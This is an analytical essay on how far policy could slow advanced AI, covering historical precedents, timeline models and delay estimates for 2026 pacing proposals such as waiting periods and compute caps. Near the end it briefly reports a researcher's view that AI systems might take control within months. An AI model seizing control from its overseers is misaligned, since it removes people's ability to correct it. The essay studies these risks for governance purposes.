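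Maas counts about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024) reports that only ten countries have built a weapon, so roughly 70% of the programmes did not produce one. President Kennedy had feared that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. These figures suggest that policy and diplomacy limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but they don't show that anyone delayed the first bomb.

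Vermeer's study for the research institute RAND compares how governments and scientists have managed nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for AI, and because they differ from one another. The four cases suggest when each approach might suit AI, but cases chosen this way can't show how often each approach succeeds. Vermeer finds that governments control physical things, such as nuclear fuel, much more easily than knowledge or software. Nuclear-style controls might therefore suit dangerous AI that needs large, traceable facilities. If dangerous AI becomes widely accessible, the rules that scientists adopted for genetic engineering may be a better model.

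### Would someone else have invented it?

Another collection suggests that when a technology arrives depends little on who works on it. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Most of the independent inventions came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only a few hours before Elisha Gray, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. The psychologist Dean Simonton later reanalysed the list and found that the inventors were close to interchangeable, according to Kelly (2010).

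The sociologist Robert Merton developed the idea further in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), arguing that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he claimed that every scientific discovery is in principle a multiple one, so the discoveries that need explaining are those that only one person made. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many discoveries unpublished that other scientists later made independently.

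A list that contains only repeated discoveries cannot show how common they are. Clancy looked for better evidence in *How common is independent discovery?* (New Things Under the Sun). In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they work out, separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. Disputes over who had invented something first affected only about 0.02% of successful American patent applications.

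If an ordinary idea has a 2 to 3% chance each year of being published by someone else after its discoverer abandons it, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). Clancy thinks independent discovery is much more common for ideas that researchers already know will be important. Advanced AI is clearly one of those, since many companies are openly pursuing it.

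But even important work can depend on particular people. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that American mathematicians had barely studied. One American, Persi Diaconis, was stuck on a problem for twenty years before he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on questions like it.

The delay from losing one inventor or country depends on how many others are working on the problem. Suppose five laboratories work independently, and each would need ten years on average to succeed alone. If success is equally likely at any moment, the first success comes after two years on average. Closing one laboratory raises that average to two and a half years, a delay of six months. A rule that halves the speed of all five instead raises it from two years to four.

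The lists of multiple discoveries provide little evidence about the effects of rules that bind everyone, because such rules change the conditions that led to those discoveries. Merton thought discovery was inevitable only when enough researchers had the right tools and were working on the problem. A worldwide limit on compute would reduce every developer's access to one of those tools. But if only American companies stopped, Chinese developers might pass them within months, though they would probably progress more slowly without American models to learn from.

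### Catching up after a pause

If developers can catch up quickly after a pause, even a rule that binds everyone may cause little lasting delay. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for past cases of this. The search covered 135 entries in a database of technology costs and production and 21 case studies from AI Impacts' research on sudden progress, which together contained several hundred graphs. The ideal example would show a clear trend, a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a law, and then unusually fast progress back to the old trend due to better inputs, such as engines or chips.

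None of the graphs fully matched this pattern. The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from one new record in 1947, did not resume until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. The record then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the earlier trend, and another pause followed. Progress in optical cables did catch up fully after a pause, but that pause had a technical cause, since the next design needed three improvements at once. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, so there was no sign of a sudden fall in price, although AI Impacts found no direct data on production costs.

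AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely. One study of close state referendums found that about 40% of the policies they decided were still in force a century later. Investors and skilled workers also leave a restricted field, and the workers may not return. If the field was a major buyer of an input, that input will probably improve more slowly too.

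The search is weaker evidence than several hundred graphs might suggest, because most technologies never went through a pause of this kind. Its results should be judged against the number of pauses that had an outside cause and then ended completely. AI Impacts doesn't give that number, which may be very small. If there were only three such pauses, one partial recovery would be fairly good evidence that overhang can happen. The graphs also mostly track costs and records, so they would not show finished products that were waiting for approval. For example, applications to sell medical devices jumped as soon as the FDA relaxed its rules.

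One reader of the analysis also objected that most technologies need more research on the technology itself, while the main obstacle for AI may be compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Another suggested warships as an example, because treaties limited navies between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. But the Second World War would have led to rapid building anyway, and the available data on navies are too unreliable to settle the question.

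How much AI development would catch up after a pause probably depends on how long the pause lasts and what it covers. If governments stopped companies from training more capable systems for a year but let them keep selling existing ones, the companies would still buy chips to run those systems. They might then catch up much as in Gan's model, where a twelve-month pause delays the final milestone by only about five months. A ten-year ban would probably drive away researchers and investors and slow the development of chips. AI Impacts expects progress to resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. That is more convincing for a long ban than for a short one.

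### The dispute over AI's closest precedent

Gibbons notes that people have compared AI to more than fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons seem to have become the most popular comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched only for nuclear comparisons, so the number is not evidence that they fit AI better than others. Many of the lessons do not require a close fit. For example, a nuclear policy that would clearly fail for AI can be a useful warning.

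In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI regulation to nuclear arms control rather than to nuclear energy regulation. Countries could replace nuclear power with coal, but they might fear falling behind militarily without advanced AI. AI could also be worth far more than cheap electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect governments to cooperate on AI only imperfectly, as they have on nuclear weapons. They also cite England's bans on machinery exports and the emigration of skilled workers, which were meant to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution at home and lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers got both machines and workers out, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

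They judged it unlikely that regulation would prevent AI from causing extremely fast economic growth, but they accept that it might delay that growth. A rule that delayed advanced AI by five years would hardly affect their conclusion, though it would matter a great deal for AI timelines.

Heninger thinks nuclear power is a more useful precedent than Erdil and Besiroglu do. An ordinary regulator helped stop American utilities from ordering reactors for decades, without a world government or a police state, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger argues that innovative industries do not easily move abroad, and that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments would not have to watch everyone. This is a good argument that ordinary institutions can slow a technology. But utilities could use coal instead, and China and South Korea kept building reactors, so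 the American halt is weaker evidence that one country's rules could stop AI worldwide.

Gibbons criticises the nuclear comparison for different reasons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make very consequential decisions as individuals. But a launch causes harm directly, while the harm from releasing a model comes later, when other people misuse it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Gibbons argues that the American government needs more time to deal with the risks, and does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that countries should govern AI at home before they attempt international agreements.

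Researchers also disagree about how easily governments could detect AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training AI to enriching uranium, because both need an input that is hard to make and take place at sites outsiders can find. One of its examples is a 960-megawatt data centre campus beside a nuclear power station. Hatz, however, cites critics who stress that AI is digital and hard to detect. Both views can be right, since a large data centre is easy to see, but inspectors might struggle, as Korzekwa notes, to tell whether it is being used to train an AI or update a search engine.

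Nuclear negotiators had a similar problem. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that early in 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on banning nuclear tests could be summed up in one number, how many inspections to allow each year. That summer the two countries agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to detect.

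The table compares AI with four precedents on the features that come up most often in these arguments.

| Technology | Cost of entry | Visibility | Rivals | Commercial value | Public fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Very high at the frontier, but falling for any given ability | Data centres are visible, but their use mostly is not | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries | Very high | Widespread concern, but no disaster like Hiroshima |
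| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Tests and fuel plants are often detectable | Ten countries have built them | Almost none | Very high |
| Nuclear power | High | Plants are obvious | Many utilities, but few reactor builders | High, but coal was a substitute | High after accidents |
| Gene splicing in the 1970s | Low | Experiments are easy to hide | Many laboratories | Uncertain at first | High for a few years |
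| Encryption software | Low | Almost invisible | Programmers in many countries | High | Low |

Frontier AI shares the features that made nuclear weapons easier to control, because it needs huge facilities and scarce equipment that only a few companies can supply. A major difference is that AI companies have paying users and investors who lose money when progress slows, whereas only governments bought nuclear weapons. A trained model is much more like encryption software, because anyone with a copy can pass it on at almost no cost. Rules on training new models are therefore more likely to work than rules on the spread of finished ones.

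AI may also come to resemble nuclear weapons less as training becomes more efficient. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for computer vision, in which better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every 16 or 9 months. At those rates, a system that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 7,400 or 1,000 in five years, even if chips did not improve. A strict limit on large data centres would probably slow the research that produces these savings, since fewer people could test new methods at scale. But unless that research stopped, a fixed limit on compute would restrict developers less each year, and governments would have to keep lowering it and inspect many more sites.

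## Models and forecasts of AI under different policies

How far a limit on compute would delay advanced AI depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. Timeline models treat these as separate inputs, so a forecaster can change one to represent a policy and see how far the predicted date moves.

### How a model produces a date

Many of these models use effective compute, which is the compute used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If a developer trains with twice as much compute and also finds a method that gets the same result with half the compute, effective compute rises fourfold. Forecasters estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires and project when a developer will have it.

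The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses this approach to predict when AI will automate programming. Its milestone is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group originally defined the required capability by the length of software tasks that AI could complete. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers and extrapolate that gain. For example, if AI made engineers 50% faster and the gain doubled every six months, they would be 200% faster after a year.

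Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues describes this with an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute available for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, each further percentage improvement takes more work than the last. In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, so if that compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows toward zero. This is why halving compute growth halves all progress in their model.

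They checked part of the model using two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The systems within each family share the same algorithms but were trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of compute multiplied the length of tasks they could complete by roughly the same factor. But two families are a small sample, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest systems.

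The last input is the research that AI systems do themselves. The most direct evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tests AI systems, and Anthropic gave it access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

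The estimate had a large effect on the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

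### Which inputs a policy can reach

Governments can restrict chips much more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table shows which policies affect each input most directly.

| Input | Policies that reach it | Policies that mostly miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Export controls, permits for power and data centres | Rules on which models may do research |
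| Compute used for research | Caps on research, minimum shares for customers | Testing rules for finished products |
| Human researchers | Immigration rules, research grants | Limits on chips |
| Research done by AI | Waiting periods before a new model can do research | A pause in training alone |
| Algorithms already discovered | Secrecy, protection against theft | Limits on chips |

A policy that misses the important inputs to AI progress can have very little effect. Parekh reports that Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model to estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because Anthropic's researchers and existing models can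 keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, then use them when training begins.

A rule that makes companies use more compute for safety research need not delay new capabilities either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. The company reaches each capability on the same date if the extra safety compute comes from customers, and later if it comes from capability research. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and moving compute from customers to safety research reduces it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

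### Less compute, slower research

Halving a company's research compute slows its research by less than half. Many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra compute helps less and less. Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival does research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship holds at other scales, research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, and cutting a company's compute to a quarter would roughly halve its research speed.

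The effect of slower compute growth also depends on whether humans or AI systems do the research. Whitfill and colleagues describe a second version of their model, in which algorithmic progress needs both researchers and experiments. Suppose the two matter equally and had been growing at the same rate. If compute growth halves but the number of human researchers keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress slows by a quarter. If AI systems do the research using the same limited supply of chips, growth in their number also halves, and algorithmic progress slows by half.

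A cut in compute can therefore have more effect as AI takes over research. But AI-run research might also speed itself up without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If the whole loop is strong enough, progress accelerates even when compute is fixed, and a limit on compute would delay the acceleration without preventing it.

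The second step is the most doubtful, because thousands of AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for the same chips to run experiments. Davidson argues that the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck must be wrong, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, but a bottleneck could still appear later.

### Ninety days and a fourfold cut

The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, it grows by a factor of nearly 1.8 in 90 days (2^(90/110)). The best public models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. If all progress stopped for 90 days, they would still be at 27 hours instead of about 48.

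This calculation assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued and that nobody catches up afterwards. The doubling time seems reliable. It changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. A change of that size would keep the factor between about 1.7 and 1.9. The task lengths are less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

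A fixed delay also matters more when progress is faster. Between 2019 and 2025, task length doubled about every seven months, so a 90-day halt would have held it back by a factor of only 1.3. AI now improves more in 90 days, so the same halt would hold task length back further.

A fourfold cut in training compute delays its growth by the time it would take to grow fourfold. Epoch AI's latest figure is that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grows at the same rate, and resumes that rate after the cut, the delay is log 4 / log 2.5 years, or about 18 months. If the largest training runs were instead growing fourfold each year, the delay would be 12 months.

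The cut delays a developer's access to a given amount of compute by 18 months, but it may delay a given AI ability by less, because better algorithms make up for some of the missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If the cut affects only training, and researchers keep all the compute they use for experiments, effective compute still grows by 2.5 × 3.5, or 8.75 times a year. The delay is then log 4 / log 8.75 years, or about eight months. If progress as a whole is now twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the delay is about four months.

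A permanent cut that also covers experiments would cause a much longer delay. In the version of the model where research depends only on compute, the developer's compute would always be 18 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Its algorithms would eventually fall equally far behind, so later milestones would come the full 18 months late.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Building these tools could make a later slowdown quicker to start, but would not itself delay AI.

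In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He aimed to gain perhaps an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability, and to use that time to make AI follow its developers' intentions more reliably. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier.

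Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

During a waiting period, a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. But the rule applies to each new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence,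 meaning AI far more capable than people. They conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for.

The details of the rule could change these figures. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a wait that would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90. The wait begins when the company gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, which prevents the company from secretly substituting a different one. Because the company could continue training the model during the wait, the rule would restrict the model's use for research more than its improvement.

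Limits on compute would probably have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on improving capabilities from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of accelerating progress driven by AI research) by a year. Parrack's relationship gives a similar figure. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities, so the cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3, and a year's research would take about 2.1 years.

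Lifland and colleagues also suggested stricter limits in August. Companies would have to devote at least 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving no more than 5% for capabilities. By the same calculation, research would run at little more than a quarter of its usual speed. As an alternative, they suggested letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap slows research immediately, while requiring older models has more effect in the long term, so the two would work best together.

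The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing directly | None by itself |
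| Anthropic's six-week training delay | One training run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, if used throughout | Research by new models | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | Research by new models | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |
| 60-day wait | Research by new models | 126 days for superintelligence |
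| 15% cap on capability research | Compute used for research | About a year |
| Ban on superintelligence | Development itself | As long as the ban lasts and companies obey it |

These figures are not fully independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. Their agreement with Lifland is therefore weak evidence that the model is right. The project's members also want AI to develop more slowly, but that gives them no obvious reason to underestimate the effect of a waiting period.

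### Rivals, better algorithms and enforcement

The most common objection to slowing down American AI companies is that China would take the lead. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. If the American lead is six to nine months, as Wang estimates, a year-long pause in the United States alone could erase it.

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing AI development in the United States would also slow it in China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less valuable algorithms to steal. This is plausible because distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much China would slow down.

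Parrack instead replies that the main American advantage is a much larger supply of compute. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, so it could cut its research compute by that factor and still match its rival's pace. Larsen and Dean's cap would cut it by more, leaving the American company about 10% slower than its rival. Its lead would shrink gradually, as long as export controls kept working and Chinese companies did not pool their compute.

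Parrack also argues that careful development may save time by avoiding accidents. In 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks or months. Savings of that size could offset a short waiting period but not a year-long delay.

Lifland doubts that a slowdown by the United States alone could last long enough to make advanced AI safe, which may take many years. He would prefer to pause immediately and then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, under his plan American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

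Better algorithms would also make a fixed limit on compute less effective. If algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, a developer with a quarter of today's training compute could match today's best models after about 13 months. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that algorithmic progress makes any compute hidden from inspectors more dangerous each year, and that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips.

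Regulators could revise the limit as they learn more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who knows less than the company about a technology's dangers. They prove that an adjustable cap on how fast the technology can grow gives the best guaranteed result in their model. It is also the only such policy the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's level and enforce the cap perfectly, which would be difficult for AI.

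Leicht (2026) says in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that pacing has no agreed meaning, let alone a way to enforce it. Larsen and Dean would address this by having companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify each one, and publish the totals for an auditor to verify. They admit that many jobs would be hard to classify, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research, which would discourage them from passing off capabilities work as safety research.

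Enforcement between countries would be even harder. Carlsmith notes that an international body might be unable to judge whether a new model was safe without making countries share their algorithms. Countries might refuse, or the body might gain a great deal of power over a technology that everyone wants.

Other critics think the proposals are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving fast through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop rather than slow down. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take control within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until developers have better safeguards.

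### Faster permits and more compute

Governments can also accelerate AI development. In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and their power supplies. Suppose faster permits increased available compute by 20%. At Epoch AI's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, developers would reach a given amount of compute about 2.4 months sooner (log 1.2 / log 2.5 years). The gain in capabilities would be less than 2.4 months if algorithms kept improving at the same rate as before.

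This assumes that permits are the binding constraint. A faster permit gains nothing for a company that is waiting for memory chips.

Policies that speed up construction could matter more if they prevented a long slowdown in compute growth. In a projection by Whitfill and colleagues, such a slowdown delays AI's ability to complete month-long tasks by four years. Faster permits could recover some of that time if an electricity shortage were the only cause, but they would not help a company that had run out of money.

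### Forecasting the effect and forecasting the law

Estimating what a policy would do is different from estimating whether a government will adopt it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a law that would delay a milestone by 12 months. That chance adds 2.4 months to the average forecast date, even though the law will most likely not pass.

Many published forecasts do not separate the effect of policy from the pace of technical progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, said 2047. These headline forecasts do not assume any particular policy, so an expert could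 have answered 2050 because they expected slow technical progress, regulation or both. Asking forecasters for one date with a specified law in force and another without it would show how much their forecasts depend on policy.

The AI Futures Project comes closer to this by assuming no substantial slowdown in its main forecast, then estimating how much particular policies would change it. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes an international effort to pace AI that begins before serious regulation within countries.

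So far, new evidence and different assumptions have moved these forecasts more than most of the proposed policies would. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, mainly because AI was improving faster than expected. In the model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), changing one assumption, so that AI learns more slowly to judge which research results are useful in practice, moved the automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, 20 months later. By comparison, supporters of the 15% cap on capability research estimate that it would cause a delay of about 12 months.

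Forecasting whether governments will adopt a policy is harder, because it depends on politics as well as technology. The proposed ban on superintelligence has not become law. Leicht expects governments to attempt some form of pacing in the near future, but gives no probability. Leicht also thinks very fast progress or further accidents would eventually alarm politicians enough to act. If so, governments are most likely to slow AI down in the cases where it would otherwise arrive soonest. A forecaster who treats the chance of a law as unrelated to the speed of AI progress would then give too much weight to the earliest dates.
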